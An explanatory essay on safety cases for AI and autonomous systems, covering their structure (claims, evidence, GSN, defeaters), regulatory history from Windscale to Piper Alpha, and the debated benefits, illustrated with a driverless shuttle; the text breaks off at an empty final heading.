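# The claimed benefits of safety cases for AI and autonomous systems, and whether they can be achieved together

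## What a safety case is and who uses it

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways, military aircraft and medical devices, and some AI developers now write them for their models. Regulators in the UK, Norway, Australia and New Zealand require them from the operators of many hazardous systems (Sujan and Habli, 2023, *Changing the patient safety mindset*). Manufacturers of health information technology for England's National Health Service have had to submit them since 2013. Safety cases are one type of assurance case, and other types argue for security or some other property.

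In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) wrote that a safety case should make a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in the context where people will operate it. He chose "acceptably" because nobody can make a system absolutely safe, so the writer has to convince someone that the remaining risk is tolerable. He included "context" because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous in the wrong place. He used "system" broadly enough to include a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures.

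Other definitions emphasize the evidence or the documentation. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, start from a "documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing and valid argument. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), uses the term for all the documentation that a designer or operator develops to demonstrate safety. These definitions overlap a good deal, but two engineers who start from different ones could disagree about whether the same documents are a safety case.

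### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Context specifies which version of the system the claim covers, where the system is used and what it is doing. Assumptions are statements that the writer relies on but does not prove in the case.

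Older forms of assurance mostly lack the explicit argument. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, contrasts assurance cases with the guidelines for airliner software. The guidelines set 71 objectives for the most critical software but do not explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software fit to fly, though the committee that wrote the guidelines presumably had reasons. Safety cases can have the same gap. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of them, often found hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into an accident) and little explanation of how the analysis related to the safety objectives.

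Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed two-kilometre loop between its railway station and its hospital. The developer's top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on that loop. The context for this claim consists of the route map, the operating hours (daylight only), the top speed of 20 km/h and a definition of "acceptably safe". The developer takes that definition from the British legal test, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this test, an operator may stop reducing a risk only where the further cost and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

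The developer then lists the hazards and makes one subclaim for each. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, does the same for an insulin pump, whose hazards are blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. For the shuttle the subclaims are:

- The shuttle stops for people and vehicles in its path. The evidence is 400 runs against moving dummies and slow cars on a closed track, and logs from 5,000 km on the loop with a human attendant aboard.
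- Its braking and its doors do not injure passengers. The evidence is a set of deceleration measurements and a test report on the door sensors.
- When a part fails, the shuttle comes to a safe stop. The evidence is a failure analysis of the steering, brakes and computers, and trials in which engineers disabled each of them in turn.

The first subclaim assumes that the loop stays closed to through traffic, so nothing on it moves faster than 30 km/h. If the town dug up a main road and diverted cars onto the loop, every test result would still be accurate, and nobody would have seen the shuttle fail to stop for a fast car. But the evidence would no longer support the subclaim, because nobody has tested the shuttle against a car moving that fast.

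Safety engineers call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater. Hawkins distinguishes rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting challenges, which break the link between a claim and its support without settling whether the claim is true. A collision on the loop would rebut the shuttle's first subclaim, while the diverted traffic undercuts it. The developer will not notice the diverted traffic unless someone is checking the road against the list of assumptions.

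### Toulmin's model and Goal Structuring Notation

Safety engineers took much of this way of laying out reasoning from Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how people argue when they cannot prove their conclusions. His model has six elements. For the shuttle's first subclaim, the data are the results of the track runs, and the claim is that the shuttle stops for people in its path. The warrant is the reason the data support the claim, in this case that a vehicle that stops for a moving dummy will also stop for a pedestrian. Backing is support for the warrant, such as measurements of how closely a dummy's sensor readings match a person's. A qualifier, such as "almost always", is the strength of the claim. A rebuttal is an exception to the claim, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van inside the braking distance.

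Bishop and colleagues match the common vocabulary to Toulmin's model. Their claims are Toulmin's claims, their evidence is his data, and their argument is his warrant and backing together. Their scheme leaves out qualifiers and rebuttals, the two elements that express doubt. Hawkins includes rebuttals by having the developer look for challenges to each layer of claims before going on to the next.

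Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence is unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind contested fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not even agree on the premises, and in Rushby's view he gave up logic's main advantage, the ability to check reasoning separately from the subject matter. Rushby would confine all uncertainty to the steps that rest directly on evidence and require every step above them to follow deductively. The shuttle case does not meet this requirement. Its three subclaims entail the top claim only if the developer adds a fourth, that the list of hazards is complete, which is hard to support. Rushby calls his proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

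In 1995, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in *Safety Case Development* that they had always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to follow the reasoning. Often a convincing argument was there, but the reader had to find it. Their group at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, called "goals". Parallelograms contain "strategies", which describe how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. The breakdown stops at "solutions", circles that refer to items of evidence. Other symbols show context, assumptions and justifications.

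In a GSN diagram of the shuttle case, the route and the definition of "acceptably safe" are attached to the side of the top claim. The strategy (argue over each hazard in the hazard log) is below that claim, followed by the three subclaims and then the circles for the track runs and other evidence. The assumption about through traffic is beside the first subclaim, so a reader who hears of the roadworks can find it and follow the lines upward to see what it affects. A claim may have more than one strategy. In Kelly's example, the control software of an industrial press, the writer argues that the logic is free of faults both because it meets every safety requirement and because the identified software hazards are absent.

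The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Argument-Evidence, from the consultancy Adelard, where Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra worked. Rushby finds the two notations similar except for their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though Adelard's method puts more emphasis on justifying each step and GSN on overall structure. He also complains that neither has a fully defined meaning. When he wrote, engineers were still debating how to interpret GSN's context symbol, so two people could read the same diagram differently.

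### The case and the report

A safety case report summarises the safety case at a particular time, usually for a regulator or other decision-maker. Many engineers and some standards use "safety case" for both the report and the case it summarises. Kelly lists typical headings for a report, including scope, system description, hazards, risk assessment, testing and conclusions. In the nuclear industry, the report may be only the top level of a large set of documents. ONR describes a summary document with reports on individual facilities beneath it, followed by design justifications, then calculations and experimental data.

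For the shuttle, the report might be forty pages that the developer sends to the transport authority in March. The safety case also includes the hazard log, the track data, the maintenance schedule and the reasoning that connects them, and it has to change when the roadworks begin, regardless of what the March report contains. Kelly points out that an organisation can have a document entitled "Safety Case", with all the expected headings, and still have no safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument.

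### From rules to goals

Prescriptive regulation specifies the steps developers must take or the design rules they must meet. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery in northern England broke and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Rushby, who recounts the case, considers such rules effective when people apply them diligently, but they are based on past accidents and don't help anticipate new ones. This limitation matters more as systems become less like their predecessors.

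Goal-based regulation, which sets the safety outcome and leaves developers to show how they meet it, is older than the safety case. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, cites a 1961 British factory law that restated earlier law: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory owner had to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

Safety cases spread after three British accidents. In October 1957 a fire burned in the core of a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs after the fire, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory. These early cases were narratives that described a design and the reasons for it.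 Rushby dates the use of explicit arguments in safety cases to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design with computers in its shutdown system and engineers found no good way to fit the computers into the narrative.

The general principles came from a planned review, not a disaster. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk be responsible for controlling it, that regulations set goals, and that precautions be proportionate to the risk. Two years later a badly executed modification at a chemical plant in Flixborough released several tonnes of cyclohexane, and the explosion killed 28 people. British experts drew up a strategy for such plants. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976, the European Community adopted a directive that drew heavily on their ideas. From 1984 British manufacturers who handled dangerous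 substances had to write safety reports on their sites.

Offshore oil stayed outside this system until after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Barrell (1992) explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* how this went further than the rules on land. He was then head of the new offshore safety division at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A chemical manufacturer had to supply certain information, whereas a platform operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse the demonstration.

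The resulting system is partly goal-based and partly prescriptive. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence by running the installation in any way other than the one it describes. In effect, the operator writes its own prescriptive rules and the regulator enforces them.

### Who uses a safety case

The developer usually writes the case, or most of it. Developers want approval at a bearable cost, and they want to find the flaws in their reasoning before anyone else does. Wilson and colleagues argued that a clear goal structure makes the developer more likely to see a flaw and remove it before submission. The shuttle's developer can treat 400 track runs as sufficient only because of the assumption about through traffic.

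An independent assessor, an engineer outside the development team who checks the case, wants to be able to challenge it. The argument must be explicit enough for the assessor to doubt one test result and see how much of the rest depends on it. The regulator has to decide whether to permit the system, and needs grounds for refusing. Wilkinson adds that a good case identifies what is critical to safety, so that inspectors can concentrate on it. A regulator might well make the shuttle's assumption a condition of the permit.

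The operator needs something closer to a manual, with the limits within which the system is safe, the maintenance it requires, and what staff must do when something goes wrong. For the shuttle, this includes an instruction to check each morning that the road is still closed. ONR regards the operator's use as the primary purpose of a nuclear safety case. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (June 2026), in which ONR announced simpler guidance, suggests that practice has drifted away from this purpose. ONR wants operators to return to practical documents that they use to run their plants, instead of documents written mainly to satisfy regulatory process.

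Executives are accountable for safety but do not operate the equipment. They want an accurate and objective account of the risks that is short enough to use when they decide whether to launch, pay for a further safeguard or suspend the service.

Members of the public seldom read a safety case, though they bear some of the risk. They want to know why the authorities consider a system safe enough and whether anyone independent has checked. The shuttle's passengers, for example, might reasonably ask who would tell them about the diverted cars. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, found in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. HSE quoted this criticism when it set out its own approach to tolerable risk.

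Wilson and colleagues noted in 1995 that the people involved with a safety case have "differing, and often conflicting" requirements for it, and that the conflict can make both its purpose and its reasoning unclear. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) asked whether safety cases can deliver all the benefits that proponents claim for them, and whether they can do so at the same time. For the shuttle, the question is whether one safety case can serve the developer, assessor, regulator, operator, executives and passengers.

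## The benefits that proponents claim

Proponents have been making claims for safety cases since the 1990s, and what they promise depends a good deal on whom they want to persuade. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill collected the claims in work for NASA. Their first report, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), presents twelve example uses from a range of fields. In a second, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), they extracted seven claims, which Habli and colleagues list:

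1. Assurance cases are successful where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier norms did.
4. They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
5. They address modern certification challenges.
6. They offer an efficient path to certification, compared with other approaches.
7. They provide a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

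Rinehart and colleagues then checked the claims against case studies and interviews, and mostly found support for them. However, the claims describe results but not how a safety case would produce them.

### The mechanism behind each claim

Winstead (2025), in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, treats the claim about suitability as fundamental and the other six as benefits. The suitability claim is nearly empty until someone specifies where assurance cases are suitable. Winstead considers prescriptive rules adequate for well-established technology with a simple design and limited consequences if it fails. Developers need explicit goals and arguments when the technology is new, the design is complex and a failure would be serious. The McDermid Square, a diagram in a 2007 British defence standard, treats the same idea as a matter of degree. The developer has to supply more argument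 and evidence when the problem and the solution are less familiar. Winstead also allows a mixture of rules and arguments. If the driverless shuttle has doors of a type that thousands of buses already use, the developer could show that they meet an existing standard and write an argument only for the driving software.

The claim that safety cases are comprehensive depends on starting from the whole system. A developer who tests parts against their specifications can pass every part and still miss problems in how they interact. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) argues that assurance cases also cover interactions that may have unexpected effects. On the shuttle, the door controller might treat any full stop as an arrival and unlock the doors after an emergency stop in the middle of the road, even though the brakes and the doors had both passed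 their tests. Rushby (2016), writing about airliners, knew of no aircraft incident caused by faulty implementation of the software, but knew of several caused by faults in the software's requirements, which a separate guideline covers.

The word "alone" makes the claim easier to defend, because it means comparing conventional methods plus an argument with the same methods without one. The assurance case could be less comprehensive only if preparing it took resources away from other safety work, which Habli and colleagues think likely.

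When a regulator requires a safety case, the developer becomes responsible for choosing the safety measures and defending the choice, whereas a developer who has followed prescriptive rules can point to those rules after an accident. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, consider this efficient for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, because developers tend to know more than regulators and have more resources. A developer who writes a case voluntarily takes on no new legal duty, but the document can still establish who does what. MITRE (2022), an American research organisation, lists questions that different people have about a system, including the operator's "Am I responsible if it makes a mistake?" and the creator's question about liability. A shuttle safety case that assigned the morning road check to a named member of the operator's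 staff would partly answer both.

Proponents claim that safety cases organise information so that readers can follow the reasoning. Like Wilson and colleagues, Weinstock (2008) complained in *Assurance Cases* that readers have to dig for the reasoning, and added that people confuse what they did with why it makes the system safe. A report of 400 track runs, for example, records what the shuttle's developer did. If a safety case links the runs to a claim about pedestrians, an assessor who learns that every dummy wore a bright jacket can see that this claim is now in doubt. Weinstock also expected people in meetings to agree sooner on what evidence they need and what it means.

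Proponents mostly use "modern certification challenges" to mean technology that arrives before the rules for it. NASA (2017) called goal-based regulation attractive for unmanned aircraft and autonomous systems, which lack performance standards. A safety case doesn't require the body of experience and the committee that a standard does, only someone who can explain why the evidence about the particular system is enough. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* says more cautiously that the explicit argument can "in principle" let engineers fit the assurance to the system and adapt faster than guidelines do. The developer still needs the evidence, which is usually scarce for a new technology.

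Efficiency is the least obvious of the seven claimed benefits, since writing an argument is extra work. Proponents expect developers to save effort by skipping work that the argument does not need. Winstead quotes a NATO engineering standard according to which assurance cases let engineers perform "only the actions necessary to provide adequate justification". Weinstock adds that analysis can replace some tests, and that developers can reuse an argument that has convinced people before. But proponents disagree about this claim. Winstead prefers prescriptive rules wherever they are adequate, because a checklist gives high confidence that approval will come on time. Buhl and colleagues also expect that demonstrating compliance with rules will often be cheaper for developers, unless the rules are so badly drafted that they require unnecessary work.

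A safety case can help a developer show that it took reasonable care (due diligence), because it can record what the developer knew and why it accepted the remaining risk. *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024), a presentation about a software tool for building safety cases, describes a safety case as an auditable and authoritative record that the developer has identified the risks and understands them well. The record can also count against the developer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a safety case after the event to assess whether a developer was negligent in releasing a model.

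### Benefits to the engineers who write the case

Most of the seven claims are about approval. Safety engineers also claim that a safety case improves the design while they are still working on it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) describes both uses, helping developers manage safety and helping regulators evaluate it.

One claim is that writing the case exposes gaps. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an international systems engineering standard that Winstead quotes, an assurance case can identify gaps in the requirements and help engineers derive new ones to fill them. Suppose an engineer is writing the subclaim that the shuttle comes to a safe stop when a part fails. She has to define "safe stop", and realises that a shuttle stranded across the hospital's ambulance entrance would not count as one. No requirement covers where the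 shuttle may stop, so she adds one, and the designers fit a reserve battery that can move a stranded shuttle clear of the entrance.

Proponents also make the broader claim that engineers become more aware of risk because they have to explain the system to someone else. Habli and colleagues note that if safety cases work by pushing engineers to understand their system better, a tool that generated the argument could remove this benefit along with the labour. This is awkward for their own field, where researchers often present the manual work as a weakness and offer to automate it.

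Writing down assumptions is meant to make it easier to assess the impact of later changes, such as the diverted traffic on the shuttle's loop. Weinstock lists assessing the impact of changes among the uses of an assurance case, and Buhl and colleagues claim the same benefit when safeguards stop working.

A safety case can improve design decisions only if it is written while they are still being made. Hawkins warns that some developers write it at the end of development, when it can no longer influence the design. By then they are under pressure to show that the system is safe, which makes confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, more likely. If the shuttle's engineer had started writing after the vehicles were built, she might well have defined "safe stop" so that the ambulance entrance counted. Ewen Denney, who helped develop a NASA tool for safety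 arguments, thinks the work should also continue after launch. In an interview that NASA quotes, he said that the safety case is traditionally "a static thing". He said it should instead be an active framework for governing one's activities, which engineers update as they learn how well their safeguards work.

Weinstock also proposes that managers use the case to set go/no-go criteria at different stages of development, track progress towards certification and direct scarce assurance resources. He hopes for a change in engineering culture, with more attention to evidence and what it means.

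Proponents ultimately hope that safety cases will lead to fewer accidents. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) says assurance cases play a "critical role in helping prevent system failure" and lists standards that promote them, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous products. It also lists the airliner software guidelines, which Rushby uses as his example of assurance *without* an explicit argument. Writing a case prevents a failure only if the engineer notices the gap, persuades colleagues to pay for a fix, and gets a fix that works. For example, if a manager refused to pay for the shuttle's battery, the engineer would be more aware of the risk, but the shuttle would be no safer.

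### The claims for AI

Writers on AI adopted most of these claims and added others suited to a field with few settled standards. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues begin with the difficult decisions companies and regulators will face about whether to train and deploy more advanced models. Other researchers had called on developers to provide evidence of safety but had not specified what that evidence should look like. A safety case would organize the evidence and show how different kinds of it combine.

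Buhl and colleagues describe a possible process in which one team at a company writes the safety case, a separate team reviews it, and senior managers use it to decide whether to start a training run or release a model. They contrast this with a looser practice in which managers receive separate pieces of evidence but no argument about what the evidence shows as a whole. They expect the argument to be most useful to managers who don't know the system well, because it explains why a given test result matters and under what conditions the system is safe.

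Proponents also claim that a safety case would test a company's own policies. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require extra safeguards above them. A company can follow its framework and still be wrong about where the danger starts. A safety case would have to justify the thresholds as well as show that the model is below them. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to pose that risk, and leaves a margin for later improvements, such as a year's progress in prompting. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

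Flexibility matters more for AI than for shuttle doors because the argument may have to change. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue at first that their models are incapable of causing a catastrophe. For more capable models, developers would argue that control measures prevent one, then that the models reliably behave as intended, and eventually that trustworthy AI advisers consider the systems safe. A rule that required only tests of dangerous capabilities would suit the first argument, but it would be little help to a regulator assessing a model that clearly has those capabilities and depends on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues add that fixed rules give developers no incentive to invent safety practices beyond those required.

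They recommend safety cases over rules only in some circumstances. They think cases are preferable where experts cannot specify adequate rules, where rules are slow to change, and where developers know much more than regulators. It also helps if the risk is high and the requirement covers only a few companies that can bear the cost. They consider most of these conditions likely to hold for frontier AI, but call high risk only "possible", because experts disagree about it. The drawbacks include less consistent enforcement, and outsiders may find it harder to check the regulator's work if the cases are long, technical and partly secret. Clymer and colleagues would give up some flexibility over time. They want regulators to start with soft guidelines and turn them into hard standards where appropriate, because hard standards are more objective and make developers easier to hold to account.

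Buhl and colleagues also think safety cases could build trust among governments, users and businesses that make products with the model. They propose that regulators require developers to submit safety cases even where regulators have no power to block a release. Regulators would then learn the best current safety practices and could use that knowledge to write rules for less advanced systems.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) proposes extending the method beyond safety to structured arguments about the ethical properties of data-driven technologies. It says this should bring many of the same benefits, though it calls the evidence on how far projects obtain them inconclusive.

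### The claims side by side

The table sorts the benefits by who gains and by whether the gain comes from writing, reading or requiring the safety case. Proponents seldom make this last distinction, so the third column is based mostly on the mechanisms described above. "Rinehart" refers to the seven claims from 2017, as Habli and colleagues list them.

| Claimed benefit | Who gains | Writing, reading or requiring | Who makes the claim |
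|---|---|---|---|
| Success where the method is suitable | Not specified | All three | Rinehart |
| More comprehensive assessment | Developer, regulator | Writing | Rinehart; *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* |
| Clearer responsibility | Regulator, public | Requiring | Rinehart; Buhl and colleagues |
| Better-organised information | Assessor, regulator | Reading | Rinehart; Weinstock |
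| A route to approval for new technology | Developer, regulator | Requiring | Rinehart; NASA |
| More efficient certification | Developer | Writing | Rinehart; Weinstock |
| A record of due diligence | Developer, executives | Writing | Rinehart; *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* |
| Better understanding of the system and its risks | Engineers | Writing | Habli and colleagues, as a possibility |
| Earlier discovery of gaps | Engineers | Writing | ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, in Winstead; Buhl and colleagues |
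| Better design decisions | Engineers, users | Writing, during design | Hawkins; *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* |
| Explicit assumptions, so that people see what a change affects | Operator, assessor | Writing and reading | Buhl and colleagues; Weinstock |
| A basis for decisions to build or deploy | Executives, regulator | Reading | Clymer and colleagues; Buhl and colleagues |
| Freedom to choose and improve safety methods | Developer | Requiring a case in place of rules | Buhl and colleagues; NASA |
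| Trust | Users, governments, business customers | Reading | Buhl and colleagues |
| Knowledge of current safety practice | Regulator | Requiring and reading | Buhl and colleagues |
| Fewer system failures | Public | All three | *LLMs as Judges* |

### Graydon's testable claims

Habli and colleagues consider the seven claims too coarse to study easily. "More comprehensive" has no unit, and "conventional methods" could mean a hazard log or the full set of airliner guidelines. *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (Graydon, 2020) builds on the work of Rinehart and colleagues to derive testable hypotheses. Habli and colleagues quote the template: a form of argument produces more, or better, value of some kind for some actor than an alternative does. To fill it in, a researcher has to specify the alternative, which most proponents leave vague.

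A filled-in version of the claim about organising information might be that a GSN diagram lets an independent assessor trace the consequences of a bad test more quickly and accurately than a prose report of the same evidence does. A researcher could give the diagram to half of a group of assessors and the report to the other half, tell both groups that one batch of the shuttle's track runs was invalid, and count how many of the affected claims each assessor found.

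The claim about gaps might be that engineers who begin a structured argument during design find more missing requirements than they would with only a hazard log. This is much harder to test, because a second team would have to design the same shuttle with only the log, and someone would have to decide which missing requirements mattered.

The template has a blank for the actor because one form of argument can help some people and hinder others. Graydon warned in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that writing arguments in formal logic might reduce their benefits by limiting the audience. For example, a formal version of the shuttle case could help an engineer who has a tool for checking logic, but the operator's staff could not read it. Other claims do not fit the template well. Whether responsibility shifts to the developer depends on what the law requires and very little on the form of the argument.

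Habli and colleagues object that the template leaves out the type of system and the setting in which people build and use it. A diagram might help a lot with the shuttle's driving software but hardly at all with its doors. Researchers cannot easily control for these differences in real projects, because managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice.

Their other objection is that Graydon's hypotheses, which are many small claims that one thing varies with another, do not obviously fit together. If studies confirmed both of the shuttle hypotheses, researchers would know that assessors trace faults faster with a diagram and that engineers find more gaps when they write an argument early. But they would not know whether either result made the shuttle safer, or whether a diagram that the developer had tidied up for the assessor would still lead the engineers to notice the ambulance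 entrance.

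## Rival views of what a safety case is for

Whether one safety case can deliver all these benefits depends partly on what people think it is for, and they disagree. Graydon wrote two papers about this in 2017, *The Many Conflicting Visions of 'Safety Case'* and *The Safety Argumentation Schools of Thought*. A school of thought here is a view of a safety case's main purpose, and therefore of what makes one good. Habli and colleagues cite Graydon's work on the different interpretations of safety cases and the range of claims people make for them. They ask whether the schools recommend incompatible things, but do not list the schools or answer the question.

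Graydon had already warned in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that any statement of purpose would be a generalisation, because so many industries and regulators use safety cases. At least six views recur in the literature, whether or not they match Graydon's schools. Writers treat a safety case as a piece of reasoning, a means of communication, a way for engineers to think, a means of persuading an assessor, a record for accountability, or an input to a decision. Many combine several views.

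### Reasoning and communication

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), Rushby gives an assurance case two purposes, reasoning and communication. For reasoning, the argument should approach the standards of mathematical proof, even if its starting evidence is open to doubt. For communication, the case has to help people grasp its essence, explore its details and challenge it.

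He matches these purposes to two kinds of doubt. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and proof-checking software can remove it. Epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are accurate and complete. Only people can deal with it, because a proof checker can't detect that the engineers left a hazard off their list.

Rushby tried this on a small published example. It included an argument that three hazards were under control, and separately cited records showing that engineers had developed the software with the required rigour. When he translated the example into the language of a proof checker, he found that nothing connected the software records to the hazards. He supposed that the failure probabilities for the hazards assumed reliable software, and that the rigorous development was meant to make it reliable, but the example did not include this reasoning.

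To help with communication, Rushby adds a switch, called a defeater, to every premise. A premise *p* becomes "if not *d*, then *p*", where *d* is the defeater. All the defeaters start off, so the top claim follows. A reviewer who doubts a premise turns on its defeater and sees which claims lose their support. In the shuttle case, turning on the defeater for "the loop stays closed to through traffic" would remove the support for the first subclaim and the top claim. The reviewer could also work backwards, by supposing that the shuttle has failed to stop for a car and using the software to find which premises might be wrong.

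Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) requires the finished reasoning to make belief in the top claim indefeasible. This means that people have considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment or, more realistically, that they cannot imagine any that would. Rushby illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell, in which Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true only by luck, because she never considered that the clock might be faulty. By the same standard, a shuttle's safety case that ignored diverted traffic would be inadequate even if roadworks never diverted any.

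This standard depends on the imagination of the people who apply it. To address this, Rushby would have several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters. He expects the argument to have gaps during development and review, but requires every reasoning step to be deductive in the finished argument.

He also connects confidence in the case to the risk of failure, using research from Adelard and City University in London:

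P(failure) = P(failure | faulty) × (1 − P(no faults))

Suppose the shuttle case justifies 90% confidence that the shuttle has no faults, where a false assumption about the road counts as a fault. Suppose also that a faulty shuttle would fail to stop on one trip in 100. The chance of failure on a given trip is then 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. A developer who gave the argument no credit would have to assume the shuttle was faulty and show the one-in-1,000 figure by testing, which takes far more trips than showing one in 100.

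The benefit is clearer over a long period. A faulty shuttle would almost certainly fail within 1,000 trips, but a shuttle without faults would never fail, so the chance of service without a failure never drops below 90%. Rushby thinks this kind of reasoning helps explain why aircraft certification works, even though no manufacturer could test an aircraft for the whole life of its fleet.

An engineer can judge that a strong safety argument deserves 90% confidence, but can't derive that number from the argument without a normative theory that makes trustworthy predictions about the accuracy of safety claims. Graydon (2013) observed in *A Perspective on Safety Argumentation* that research had not yet produced such a theory.

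Graydon also questions how much deduction achieves. A writer can make an argument like the shuttle's deductive by adding the premise that the list of hazards is complete, but this only moves the uncertainty into the premise. Rushby accepts that justifying such a premise is a major part of the case and lies outside the proof. He still wants deductive steps because reviewers can check them one at a time, and a real case typically runs to thousands of pages, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

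Graydon doubts that using formal logic in assurance arguments is worthwhile. *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed twenty papers that proposed some form of it. Few explicitly claimed a benefit, and none supported the claim with substantial evidence.

Graydon's own list of purposes puts more weight on communication. Readers should learn from a case what "adequately safe" means for the system, how the designers assume people will use it, and which safety considerations matter most. These readers include designers, certifiers, operators who change procedures, and engineers who monitor safety in the field. Some will struggle with diagrams as well as logic. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-Graphically-Inclined* offers two alternatives to diagrams, one structured like a monograph and one laid out as a table.

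### A way for engineers to think

Hawkins's method of challenging each layer of claims comes close to treating a safety case as a way of thinking, valuable mainly for what engineers discover while writing it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) similarly describes the use of safety cases as a "shared mindset" about how to manage safety and provide evidence for it, not just as producing a document.

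The role of evidence depends on what a safety case is for. Rushby argues that the role of testing in assurance is to provide confidence in particular subclaims, not to search for faults. But if a safety case is meant to help engineers think, searching for faults is the main reason to gather evidence. A draft in which the shuttle's engineers had crossed out half their claims could be a success, provided they changed the design as a result.

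Who writes the safety case also matters. Habli and colleagues say a study might find, for example, that contradictions discovered by the writers can change the design engineers' view of how safe the system is, but that the effect depends heavily on whether the engineers regard the writers as competent and senior. They also think safety case work could have no effect if the writers were so isolated that the developers never saw it. For example, a consultant in another building could write a flawless argument about the shuttle that the design team never reads.

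### A means of persuading an assessor

Brunel and Cazin proposed translating safety arguments into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. But they wrote, in a passage Graydon quotes, that the aim was "to convince, not a specialist of temporal logic, but a certification authority", so they considered "pretty" presentation a major concern too. Rushby also accepts that a safety case is ultimately about persuasion, because its writers have to get regulators and certifiers to share their beliefs about the system.

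The developer has the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe a starting assumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A good case is therefore one that a competent and sceptical assessor accepts.

The word "competent" is essential because a hurried assessor might accept the shuttle case without asking about the road. The developer would then have persuaded someone, but the shuttle would still be unsafe once the traffic changed. Bishop and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring the argument to be valid as well as convincing. Similarly, if an assessor refuses the case, the case has failed only if the shuttle is in fact safe enough. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues worry about assessors accepting unsafe systems. They say safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because it is very difficult to write an adequate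 one or review it effectively.

### A record for accountability

Operators of small unmanned aircraft achieve acceptable safety partly through airworthiness and partly through restrictions on how the aircraft fly. In *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, Denney and Pai use a structured argument to bring the two together in "a centralized record" of the work on managing risk.

According to Graydon, a British defence standard requires military contractors to maintain the safety case throughout the contract. The case must record the safety committee's key decisions and data from the system's use that could validate or refute the contractors' reasons for thinking the system safe.

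A record of this kind should let an accident investigator find out who accepted which risk, when, and what they knew. It does not have to persuade anyone, and it can be a good record of a bad decision if it is honest. If the shuttle's operator learned of the roadworks on Monday and kept running the service until Thursday, the record should contain both dates. Rushby would also preserve reviewers' challenges and the developer's responses, but to help with later revisions and reviews rather than to assign blame.

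### An input to a decision

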